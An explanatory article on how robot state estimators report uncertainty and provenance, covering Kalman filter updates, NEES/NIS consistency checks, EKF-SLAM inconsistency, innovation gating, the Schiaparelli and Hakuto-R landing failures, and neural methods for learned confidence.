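# Uncertainty and provenance in robot state estimation, and their use in planning

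## What does a robot's state estimator report, and why is a best guess not enough?

State estimation uses a robot's sensor readings to infer things the robot cannot observe directly, such as its position, its speed, or whether the shelf in front of it is clear. The planner, the software that chooses the robot's actions, works from the resulting state estimate because it has no other access to the world. The classic method, the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960, computes an expected error along with every estimate. Many newer robots use neural networks that compress camera images into an internal description of the scene, and these networks need not output an expected error. A planner that receives only the description cannot distinguish a good estimate from a bad one.

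### State, measurement and belief

For a delivery robot rolling down a corridor towards a wall, the state is the true distance to the wall. A fuller model would also include the robot's speed and the position of anything it might hit. A measurement is what a sensor returns, such as a reading of 12.0 m from a laser rangefinder. The two differ because sensors err and because several states can produce the same reading. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, gives the example of a robot that must pick up an oil container without knowing how full it is. A nearly empty container may topple when the robot grips it from the side, but it looks the same as a full one.

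LaValle (2020), in *Sensors and Information Spaces*, counts three sources of information about a hidden state: the initial conditions, the sensor observations, and the actions the robot has already carried out. For the delivery robot these are the position of its charging dock, the rangefinder readings, and the wheel commands since it left. An estimator can boil all of this down to one number. It can also keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. Kurniawati writes the update of a belief $b$, after an action $a$ and an observation $o$, as Bayes' rule:

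$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$. Multiplying by $Z(s',a,o)$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that a door is open, and its detector outputs "open" for 90% of open doors and 20% of closed ones. One "open" output raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

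A single guess can fall where the true value could not be. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either of two identical corridors, with a wall 4 m ahead in one and 16 m ahead in the other. The average distance is 10 m, but neither corridor has a wall there. A planner that relied on this average and drove the robot 9 m forward would crash it half the time.

### One Kalman update

The Kalman filter keeps only the mean and variance of the distribution. When the state has several components, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each component, and its other entries record how the errors vary together. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as combining several approximations of an unknown value into a better one, with more weight on the approximations that deserve more confidence.

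Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the delivery robot's filter estimates a distance of 11.0 m with a variance of 3.5 m². The robot then drives 1.0 m closer, with a variance of 0.5 m² in the length of the drive. The variances of uncorrelated errors add, so the filter now predicts a distance of 10.0 m with a variance of 4 m², or a standard deviation of 2 m. The rangefinder then returns 12.0 m, with a variance of 1 m².

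| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation (measurement minus prediction) | 12.0 − 10.0 | 2.0 m |
| Gain | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.8 |
| New estimate | 10.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 | 11.6 m |
| New variance | (1 − 0.8) × 4 | 0.8 |

The gain is the share of the innovation that the filter accepts. Pei and colleagues derive it by finding the weighted average of the prediction and the measurement with the smallest variance. With a weight $\alpha$ on the measurement, the variance in this example is $4(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2$, which reaches its minimum of 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.8$. A plain average ($\alpha = 0.5$) would give 1.25, worse than the rangefinder alone. Ignoring the prediction ($\alpha = 1$) would give 1, so including it lowers the variance even though it is the less accurate input.

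The derivation does not need bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors; Pei and colleagues call the belief that it does a common misconception. It does need the errors of the two inputs to be uncorrelated, and the usual formulation also assumes that neither input has systematic error. In an example from *Do we always need a filter?* (2014) with the same ratio of variances, inputs with variances of 400 and 100 fuse into an estimate with a variance of 80. A draw from the fused distribution is then closer to the truth than a draw from the wider input about 73% of the time. According to the same paper, the two inputs to filters of this type are rarely both unbiased.

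The measured value does not appear in the last row of the table. If the rangefinder had returned 18.0 m, the new estimate would be 16.4 m, but the variance would still be 0.8. The innovation would show the 8 m difference between prediction and sensor, but a planner that receives only the mean and variance would not have that information.

### Same mean, different variance

LaValle describes two ways for a robot to use what it has learned. The classical way is to estimate the state and then treat the estimate as certain, which works if the estimate is reliable enough. The other is to plan directly from the information itself. The delivery robot shows where the classical way fails.

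Suppose the planner is considering a 9 m drive toward a wall, and the estimated distance to the wall is 11.6 m. If the errors are Gaussian, the probability that the wall is nearer than 9 m is about 0.2% with a variance of 0.8 m², and about 19% with a variance of 9 m². If a collision has a penalty of 100 and stopping for another look has a penalty of 5, the expected penalty for driving is about 0.2 in the first case and 19 in the second. The robot should therefore drive in the first case and look again in the second. A planner given only the 11.6 m estimate would drive the full 9 m in both. To keep the risk at 0.2% with the larger variance, the robot could drive only about 2.9 m. These figures are illustrative and ignore the error that the drive itself adds.

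### What the variance covers

In the simplest case, an engineer measured the scatter of repeated rangefinder readings and entered the variance, 1, into the filter. Scatter of this kind is called aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). Its counterpart is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines as a lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the domain in which it is valid. If nobody has ever pointed this rangefinder at glass, the uncertainty about the size of its error on a glass wall is epistemic, and the filter's variance of 1 does not cover it.

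Random and systematic errors need different remedies. Pei and colleagues point out that averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose glass adds 0.5 m to every reading. Averaging 100 independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, lowers the computed standard deviation to 0.1 m but leaves the 0.5 m bias, so the estimator reports more confidence in an estimate that is still wrong.

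The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible noise. For instance, part of the rangefinder's scatter might come from vibration, and an accelerometer could account for that part.

Whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from, which is a problem for the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a deliberately extreme case with two places to sample. Every label at the first place is a fair coin flip, and the label at the second equals a hidden bit. If all the training data comes from the first place, uncertainty about a label at the second stays at one full bit however much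 data arrives, but a single sample from the second place removes it. Young also shows that if a small fraction of the data comes from the second place, the uncertainty does fall, and the number of samples required grows as one over that fraction. If one in ten thousand of a robot's readings comes off glass, a thousand more readings from the same corridors will do very little to reduce its uncertainty about glass. Taking another measurement may therefore not help an uncertain robot unless the measurement is of a different kind.

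### Calibration and changed conditions

How far a stated uncertainty can be trusted depends partly on whether the estimator is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency or size of its errors. If it assigns a probability of 90% to "the shelf is clear" on a thousand occasions, the shelf should be clear on about 900 of them. For reported intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value.

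An estimator can have good coverage overall but very bad coverage in particular conditions. For example, in a building where 90% of the walls are plaster and 10% are glass, an estimator's 90% intervals might contain the true distance 99% of the time on plaster but only 9% of the time on glass. Overall coverage is then 90%, as it should be. If the robot moves to a building where half the walls are glass, coverage drops to 54%, even though the estimator hasn't changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training or calibration conditions and the conditions in which the robot uses it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods try to recognise inputs unlike the training data, so that the robot might notice the glass before relying on the interval.

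A mismatch of this kind probably ended the mission of Ingenuity, NASA's small helicopter on Mars. Its navigation system was designed to track visual features on flat, pebbly ground, but by Flight 72 the helicopter was over steep and relatively featureless sand ripples. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* reports that the system's failure to provide accurate data likely set off the chain of events that ended the mission. The investigators think the most likely explanation for that failure is that the surface had too little texture for the system to track. Their account does not involve a neural network's confidence. Estimators had trouble with conditions outside their design assumptions before they used learning, and learned estimators have the same problem.

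### Same mean, same variance, different source

Suppose the estimate in the corridor example is 11.6 m with a variance of 0.8, and that the variance is accurate. The planner still lacks the source of these figures, which could be a camera image taken a twentieth of a second ago or a map surveyed six weeks ago. If they come from the map, the variance covers the surveyor's error and the robot's error in placing itself on the map, but not the chance that someone has since left a pallet in the corridor. The robot can reasonably drive on with the fresh image, but should slow down and look first with the old map, even though the estimate and variance are the same. To distinguish the two cases, the planner needs the estimate's provenance, which is the record of which sensors, times, models and earlier estimates produced it.

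About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, the helicopter lost a single image from its navigation camera, and every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp, NASA reports. The software used the wrong time for each image, so it kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter went into large oscillations. Its flight control had enough margin to tolerate them, according to Universe Today's *Ingenuity's 6th Flight Didn't Go So Smoothly*. The delivery robot would have the same problem on a smaller scale. At 1.5 m/s, an image that is 0.4 s old but carries the current time would put the wall 0.6 m too far away, and the variance for the camera's measurement noise would not change.

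### The proposal

All of this is easier to do for a distance in metres than for the quantities many learned systems compute. A world model is a learned model that represents the current state and predicts how candidate actions would change it, so that a planner can try out actions in prediction before the robot performs one. It often represents the state as a latent state, a learned vector that summarises past observations and whose components need not have physical meaning. A camera image of the corridor might become 512 numbers, none of which is the distance to the wall. Even if the network gives a variance for one of these numbers, that variance is not in square metres and doesn't show whether a 9 m drive is safe.

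In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (July 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems and defences against them, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose that the state estimator "should output uncertainty and provenance, not only a latent state", and that high uncertainty should trigger conservative planning, additional sensing or human confirmation. They worry that a world model could be confidently wrong and so approve a dangerous action, and they cite earlier work on how confidence fails under distribution shift. The two-sentence proposal includes no experiment and no threshold for "high" uncertainty, and it doesn't explain how to attach a usable uncertainty to a latent vector.

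A second survey from the same month, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by the group SparkLab with several universities, makes a similar demand of sensor fusion, the combining of several sensors into one estimate. It argues that fusion should preserve the source, freshness, uncertainty and disagreement of its inputs, because cameras, depth sensors and touch sensors may share a clock, a calibration procedure or training data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. The Kalman update above does not meet this requirement as it stands, since it combines 10.0 m and 12.0 m into a single estimate of 11.6 m. The survey also holds that uncertainty is useful only when it changes decisions. The responses it lists, which overlap with those of Liu and colleagues, are to look again, change the viewpoint, check by touch, move less, ask, or defer.

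Engineers could implement what both surveys call for with an uncertainty gate and a fallback. The gate is a rule that permits, restricts or blocks an action according to the reported uncertainty. The fallback is the simpler or more cautious behaviour the robot switches to when the gate blocks its normal plan, and it needs as much thought as the gate. The delivery robot can stop in its corridor, but SparkLab's survey points out that stopping at once can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person.

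## How can an estimator check its own stated uncertainty?

In the corridor example, the filter's new variance was 0.8 m² whether the rangefinder returned 12.0 m or 18.0 m. The same holds for Kalman filters in general. Let $P$ be the predicted covariance, $R$ the covariance of the sensor noise, and $H$ the matrix that converts a state error into the measurement error it would cause. The update is then

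$$S = HPH^\top + R, \qquad K = PH^\top S^{-1}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P - KSK^\top$$

where $S$ is the covariance that the filter expects its innovations to have, and $K$ is the gain. No measured value appears in these equations. An engineer who knew when the readings would arrive could compute every future covariance of a linear filter before the robot left its dock. The covariance follows from the engineer's assumptions about noise and motion, and it is only as good as they are.

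Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot with worn tyres travels only 0.9 m for every 1.0 m that its wheel sensors record, and that the engineer has allowed a variance of 0.01 m² per move. The robot starts with a correct estimate and a variance of 1 m². After each move it takes one rangefinder reading, which also has a variance of 1 m². After ten moves the stated variance has fallen to 0.12 m², a standard deviation of 35 cm, but the average error has grown from zero to 45 cm. If the robot keeps going, the stated standard deviation settles at about 31 cm and the average error at about 95 cm.

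### Other causes of a wrong covariance

Worn tyres make the motion model inaccurate, and a wrong figure for sensor noise causes similar problems. Correlated errors are harder to spot. If a rangefinder reading reached the filter twice through different software and the filter treated the copy as new, it would compute a variance of 0.44 m² instead of 0.8 m², although the copy adds no information. *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) describes this problem in early map-building robots, whose software updated the positions of the robot and landmarks separately, as if their errors were independent, and so computed more certainty than the data supported.

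Linearisation is another cause. The corridor filter is linear, but most robots have sensors whose readings are a nonlinear function of the state, such as a camera that measures the direction of a landmark. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) replaces this function with its tangent at the current estimate. If the estimate is off, the slope of the tangent is off too, and so is the covariance the filter computes from it.

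The last cause is wrong data association, or matching a measurement to the wrong object. A robot that mistakes the fourth door in a corridor for the third will shift its position estimate by one door and reduce the estimate's variance as if the match were right. The equivalent in simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), where a robot builds a map while locating itself in it, is a false loop closure, in which the software mistakes a new place for one the robot has already visited. Sansoni and Tosetti (2026), in *The SLAM Confidence Trap*, warn that the system can then become overconfident in a wrong position, and that the standard accuracy scores often don't show this.

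### Two consistency statistics

*CoCo-InEKF* (2026), a paper on state estimation for legged robots, calls an estimator consistent if it is unbiased and its actual error covariance matches the one it reports. Two statistics test for this. Both square an error and divide by the size the filter expected. For a true state $x$, an estimate $\hat{x}$ with covariance $P$, and an innovation $\nu$ with expected covariance $S$, they are

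$$\text{NEES} = (x-\hat{x})^\top P^{-1}(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \text{NIS} = \nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$$

The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) requires the true state, so engineers can compute it only in simulation or with an external reference such as a motion-capture system, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out. A robot can compute the normalised innovation squared (NIS) while it drives, because this requires only the measurements.

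For a consistent filter, the average NEES is the number of components in the state, and the average NIS is the number of components in the measurement. If the errors are also Gaussian, both statistics follow chi-square distributions, *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) explains, which gives thresholds for a test:

| Components | Expected value | 95% of values fall below | Central 95% range |
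|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.84 | 0.001 to 5.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.99 | 0.05 to 7.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.81 | 0.22 to 9.35 |
| 6 | 6 | 12.59 | 1.24 to 14.45 |

In the corridor, the innovation has an expected variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The reading of 12.0 m gives an NIS of 2²/5 = 0.8, well below the threshold of 3.84, and the reading of 18.0 m gives 8²/5 = 12.8, far above it. If someone measured the first distance with a tape and found 13.6 m instead of the filter's estimate of 11.6 m, the NEES would be 2²/0.8 = 5, also above the threshold.

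One high value is weak evidence of a problem, because even a perfect filter exceeds the 95% threshold one time in twenty. Testers average over many runs to narrow the range expected from a correct filter. For a three-component state, the formula in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives a central 95% range of 0.22–9.35 for one run and about 2.36–3.72 for the average of 50. An average above the range means that the filter is overconfident, which *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls "optimistic" tuning, and an average below it means that the filter overstates its errors, which the paper calls "pessimistic" tuning.

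*Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots* (2026) applies the test to a simulated robot with four independently steered wheels, where it detects a fault much like the worn tyres. When the filter kept re-estimating its wheel and sensor parameters during the drive, the mean NEES over 20 runs was 3.56 against an expected 6, so the filter was slightly pessimistic. With re-estimation switched off, the mean rose to 10.39 because the covariance did not include the error in the parameters. When the parameters also started from bad values, 5 of the 20 runs diverged completely and the mean rose to 170.75. The median was only 2.03, which on its own would have made the filter look too cautious.

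The NIS cannot reveal an error that the prediction and the measurement share, and this limitation matters more to a robot at work. If a glass wall adds 0.5 m to every rangefinder reading from the start, the filter's estimate soon becomes 0.5 m too long. The prediction and the measurement then agree, so the innovations look normal and the NIS stays near 1. An attacker can exploit this limitation.

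### Inconsistency in SLAM

Julier and Uhlmann showed that EKF-based SLAM can understate its heading uncertainty even when the filter keeps one joint covariance for the robot and all its landmarks, which researchers had for years considered enough to make it sound. They simulated a parked vehicle that starts with a heading standard deviation of 5° and repeatedly measures the range and bearing of one fixed beacon. These measurements locate the beacon relative to the vehicle but contain no information about the vehicle's absolute heading, so the heading uncertainty should stay at 5°. In the EKF it began to fall at once, and by the end of the run the heading variance was below 6% of its initial value, a standard deviation of about 1.2°.

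Julier and Uhlmann prove that the vehicle's estimate remains unchanged only if the slopes the filter used when it first placed the beacon are consistent with those in every later update. The EKF computes its slopes from noisy estimates that keep changing, so they are generally inconsistent. Increasing the assumed sensor noise, the usual remedy for an overconfident filter, does not help because the mismatch occurs at any noise level.

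They also simulated a vehicle driving in circles among five beacons. For the first 600 seconds, its errors stayed within two standard deviations and the filter appeared to work, but the map was inconsistent before 1,000 seconds. They suspected that others had missed the problem because most published runs were too short and the few long ones used a compass, which supplies the missing heading information.

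Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis (2008), in *Analysis and improvement of the consistency of extended Kalman filter based SLAM*, explain the effect in terms of what the measurements can determine. Sliding or rotating the robot and all the landmarks together would leave every relative measurement unchanged, so these measurements cannot fix the position or orientation of the map as a whole. Huang and colleagues prove that the linearised system in a standard EKF has more observable directions than the real system. The covariance therefore shrinks in directions about which the sensors supply no information, and they identify this as a primary cause of the inconsistency.

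Approximating the curve more closely does not cure the inconsistency. *Affine EKF* (2024) summarises simulations by Bailey and colleagues in which filters with smaller linearisation errors still became inconsistent eventually. The more successful repairs stop the filter from gaining information in the unobservable directions. Some constrain the points at which the filter computes its slopes, and others change the variables in which it expresses its errors. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) changes the variables, and in its simulation the information about a rotation of the whole map no longer grows. *T-ESKF* (2025) reports 1,000 simulated runs of navigation with a camera and inertial sensors, in which the average NEES, scaled so that 1 is ideal, approached 1 for every estimator tested except the standard one.

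Most of this evidence comes from simulation, where the noise usually follows the filter's own noise model. On real data, the other causes also affect the filter. *MUSE* (Kim, Che and colleagues, 2026) compares stated and actual errors on a recorded indoor drone flight, using a filter that fuses a stereo camera with inertial sensors. On average, the actual error differed from the stated one by about 90% of the stated size. The score does not show whether the actual errors were larger or smaller, so they could have been nearly twice the stated ones or only a tenth of them. The result also comes from a single flight, so it is weak evidence about such filters in general.

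Sansoni and Tosetti argue that SLAM researchers largely stopped checking whether their estimators' stated uncertainty was valid. They tie the change to g²o, an open-source framework that made it easy to minimise a map's geometric error without validating the uncertainties entered into it. They write that chi-square tests became rare in published work after its release, and that two benchmarks released in 2012 then made trajectory error the standard measure of success. They support this with a count of publications that mention uncertainty or covariance, which is a crude measure. Papers on visual-inertial navigation also still report NEES. *Observability and Consistency Analysis for Visual-Inertial Navigation with Anchored Feature Parameterizations* (2026), for example, does so over 50 runs per configuration. The criticism seems fairer for systems that researchers tune to accuracy benchmarks.

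### Innovation gating

Many filters also use the NIS to decide which measurements to accept. Innovation gating discards a measurement if its NIS is above a threshold, on the assumption that such a large disagreement comes from a faulty reading or a wrong match. With a predicted variance of 4 m² and a threshold of 3.84, the corridor filter would accept the reading of 12.0 m and discard the reading of 18.0 m. Discarding the second reading would be right if the laser had passed through an open door and hit the far wall of the next room.

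The gate can reject correct measurements when the filter is overconfident, because it relies on the filter's own covariance. Suppose the filter gives its prediction of 10.0 m a variance of 0.01 m² instead of 4 m². The wall is really 12.0 m away, and the rangefinder returns 12.0 m. The NIS is now 4/1.01 = 3.96, just above the threshold of 3.84, so the filter discards the correct measurement. It may not recover. If worn tyres add 0.1 m to the error on each move while the filter adds only 0.01 m² to its variance, exact readings after the next two moves would give NIS values of 4.32 and 4.70, and the filter would discard them too.

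Removing the gate would hardly help in this case. The gain would be 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, so the filter would move its estimate 2 cm towards a reading 2 m away.

*Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) uses a softer rule for some of its measurements. When the NIS exceeds the 99% threshold, the filter multiplies the measurement's noise covariance by the ratio of the NIS to the threshold, so an outlier has less influence but is never discarded. In the corridor, however, the sensor would still shift the estimate by about 2 cm, because the rule adjusts $R$ and the fault is in $P$.

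Gating also distorts the consistency check, because it discards the largest innovations. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) proves that statistics computed only from the accepted innovations come out too low even when the filter is correct. For a single-component measurement with a 95% gate, the average NIS drops from 1 to about 0.76. An overconfident filter can therefore appear consistent, since its gate has removed the large innovations that would have exposed the problem. Engineers who want a usable check have to record the rejected innovations too.

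### Two crashes

In October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) tried to land Schiaparelli, a test craft, on Mars. The craft tracked its attitude, the direction it pointed in, by adding up the rotation rates from its inertial measurement unit. *EXOMARS 2016*, the inquiry report by ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), describes how the attitude estimate failed. When the parachute opened, the craft swung faster than the unit could measure, and the unit flagged its reading as saturated. While the flag was set, the software assumed a constant rotation at the maximum measurable rate, although the craft was swinging back and forth. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer, and the estimate ended up wrong by about 165°, nearly upside down.

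The radar altimeter came on almost a minute after the parachute opened, and it worked correctly. To turn its slanted range readings into an altitude, the software multiplied them by the cosine of the estimated angle from vertical. That angle was over 90°, where the cosine is negative, so the computed altitude was below ground. (For a craft hanging straight down, an error of 165° turns a range of 3.7 km into an altitude of −3.6 km.) A check comparing the radar with the inertial estimate failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the craft could not land without it, and kept the wrong attitude estimate. It released the parachute and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The craft fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

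The check had detected the problem. But an innovation measures only the disagreement between a prediction and a measurement, and does not show which of them is wrong. Schiaparelli's designers had assumed in advance that the radar would be at fault, since they had planned only for radar failures. Tolker-Nielsen recommends some checks that need no statistics, such as checking that the altitude is not negative and does not go from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the craft was not upside down. The inquiry board believed that the craft might still have landed if the software had used the radar to work out its attitude.

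The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander on the Moon in April 2023 after the lander's software rejected correct altimeter data. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, its measured altitude rose sharply. The gap between the measured and estimated altitudes exceeded the software's limit, so the software classed the altimeter as faulty and ignored its data from then on, according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023). The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but when its estimated altitude was zero, it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell.

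ispace had included the rejection rule to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. It had also changed the landing site after the critical design review in 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The altimeter was working, but the software's assumptions about the terrain were wrong. ispace does not publish the threshold or any covariance, so it is unclear whether the rule was a chi-square gate or a fixed limit. Either kind can keep rejecting a working sensor's readings if the rule has no way to start accepting them again.

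In both crashes the altimeter was right and the software's estimate was wrong. Trusting the sensor might have saved Hakuto-R, but it would not have saved Schiaparelli. Schiaparelli's software did accept the radar, and its original error came from another sensor, the saturated inertial unit. When disagreement persists, an estimator should treat both the sensor and the estimate as possibly wrong and look for evidence independent of either. Hakuto-R's software had such evidence in the lander's continued descent, which would have been impossible on the surface.

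## How do learned estimators produce a confidence?

A learned estimator gets the expected size of its errors from past cases, usually ones where the true state was recorded, whereas a Kalman filter relies on an engineer's assumptions. Early versions did this without a neural network. MIT CSAIL's *Fast uncertainty quantification* describes work from 2013 to 2016 in which researchers stored a system's earlier inputs and outputs, then built a distribution for each new input from the outputs of similar stored cases. They used this to predict the covariance of velocity estimates from laser scans, among other things. For instance, if scans of bare corridors had mostly produced errors of about half a metre, a new scan of one would get a variance of about 0.25 m².

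Neural networks replace the stored cases with a learned function. The main methods differ in how much computation they need, and in whether they account for the network's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) as well as noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty).

### Predicting a mean and a variance

The cheapest method gives the network a second output. For each input it produces a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true value $y$ under that Gaussian. Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI and Robot Learning*, writes it as

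$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a large predicted variance, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to that variance. For an error of 2 m, the loss is 2.92 if $\sigma$ is 1 m, 2.11 if it is 2 m, and 2.43 if it is 4 m, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error. The network cannot predict the error on a particular image, but it can learn the typical error on similar images. For a state with several components, the second term becomes half the NEES.

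This adds almost no computation at run time and captures noise that varies with the input, such as larger errors on blurred images. It does not capture epistemic uncertainty, because the loss contains nothing about inputs that are missing from the training data, such as glass walls.

Training can also go wrong in two ways. First, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that a network with very small errors on its training data can lower its loss by shrinking its predicted standard deviations to match. Its errors on new data are larger, so it is overconfident there. Second, the loss pushes the predicted mean towards the true value with a strength of $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so a 5 m error produces a push of only 0.2 when the predicted variance is 25 m², compared with 5 when it is 1 m². *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic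 Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) finds that badly fitted regions therefore get less weight and that training often gets stuck. It proposes multiplying each push by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and recommends starting with $\beta = 0.5$, which raises the push in this example from 0.2 to 1.

### Confidence in 3D reconstruction and odometry

Several recent networks, including DUSt3R and MASt3R, turn ordinary photographs into a 3D position for every pixel, and some robots build their maps from these positions. Each position comes with a confidence $C$, which the network learns through a related loss:

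$$\ell = Ce - \alpha\log C$$

Here $e$ is the distance between the predicted and true points, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to $C$ to zero gives $C = \alpha/e$, so one can read $\alpha/C$ as the expected error. Some reconstruction software discards points below a fixed confidence, and some converts the confidence into a standard deviation.

Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, tested whether this reading holds for seven released models on 13 datasets. The confidence ranked errors fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 within an image, but understated their size. In the median case, the actual error was 2.4 times the stated one, and intervals meant to contain 90% of the true points contained 57%. The models were most overconfident where their confidence was highest,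 so a planner that trusts only the most confident points would rely on the least accurate error figures. MASt3R's errors were about twice the stated size at the low end of its confidence range and about 15 times at the top.

More training under the same loss does not help. Deng and colleagues trained a fresh confidence output for DUSt3R to the optimum, and it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on others, which is the effect Levi and colleagues describe. Rescaling the stated error $\hat\sigma$ to $e^{c}\hat\sigma^{b}$, where the constants $b$ and $c$ come from scenes with known geometry, helped more and brought coverage to about 90% over a whole dataset. But coverage was within five percentage points of 90% in only about a third of new scenes from the same dataset. Deng and colleagues found no way to predict how far a scene's errors would spread without first measuring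 that scene.

Recent work on odometry, the estimation of a robot's path from its own sensors, reports more encouraging results but tests less. *MomentBA* (2026) derives a covariance for each matched image feature from how sharply the match peaks. A point on a long edge, for example, matches almost equally well anywhere along it, so its position is uncertain in that direction. The method reduced rotation errors, which shows that the covariances are useful as weights but not that their size is right. *MAC-I²* (2026) checks size directly by plotting the predicted uncertainty of a covariance model, trained only on synthetic images, against actual errors on EuRoC, a public set of indoor drone flights. The two agree closely.

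### Ensembles and dropout

To capture epistemic uncertainty, engineers can train several networks with different random starting weights and see how much they disagree. If network $k$ of $K$ outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the combined estimate is

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k-\mu_*)^2$$

The average variance represents the noise, and the spread of the means represents what the networks do not know. Suppose five networks put a plaster wall at 11.2, 11.4, 11.6, 11.8 and 12.0 m, each with a variance of 0.3 m². The spread adds 0.08, for a total of 0.38 m². In front of glass they might output 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 m with the same individual variances, and the total would be 8.3 m². (These numbers are invented.)

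But the networks usually learn from the same data, so they can make the same error. If all five mistake the glass for an open doorway, they will agree on a distance that is much too long. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and for each estimate by the number of networks.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It runs that network repeatedly on the same input, disabling a different random selection of neurons each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. Senanayake notes that this is a rather weak approximation of the full range of networks that fit the data. The method also needs many runs per estimate.

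The amount of disagreement between predictions need not match the size of their errors either. Deng and colleagues also tested Marigold, a depth estimator whose uncertainty they took from the spread of ten sampled predictions. Its nominal 90% intervals contained only 17–41% of the true values, depending on the dataset.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to provide both kinds of uncertainty in one run. In place of a single Gaussian, it outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible Gaussians, an approach that *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced for predicting continuous quantities. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, add such an output to MASt3R. For each 3D point their system, Trust3R, produces a mean, a matrix $\Psi$ that sets the scale of the errors, and two numbers, $\kappa$ and $\nu$, that represent the strength of the evidence.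 The uncertainties are then

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\Psi}{\nu-4}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\Psi}{\kappa(\nu-4)}$$

One can think of $\kappa$ as the number of earlier observations the mean is based on. With $\kappa = 1$, the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties are equal, and with $\kappa = 100$, the epistemic uncertainty is a hundredth of the aleatoric.

But the network learns $\kappa$ from a loss rather than by counting observations. The likelihood part of that loss depends on $\kappa$ and $\Psi$ only through $\Psi(\kappa+1)/\kappa$. In one dimension, $\Psi = 5$ with $\kappa = 1$ and $\Psi = 9$ with $\kappa = 9$ both give 10, so they fit any data equally well, although the epistemic uncertainty is five times larger in the first case. Trust3R's loss also penalizes strong evidence where errors are large, so the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends partly on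 how heavily the engineers weight that penalty.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, conclude that deep evidential regression is a heuristic and does not quantify uncertainty exactly. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes from theory and experiments that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

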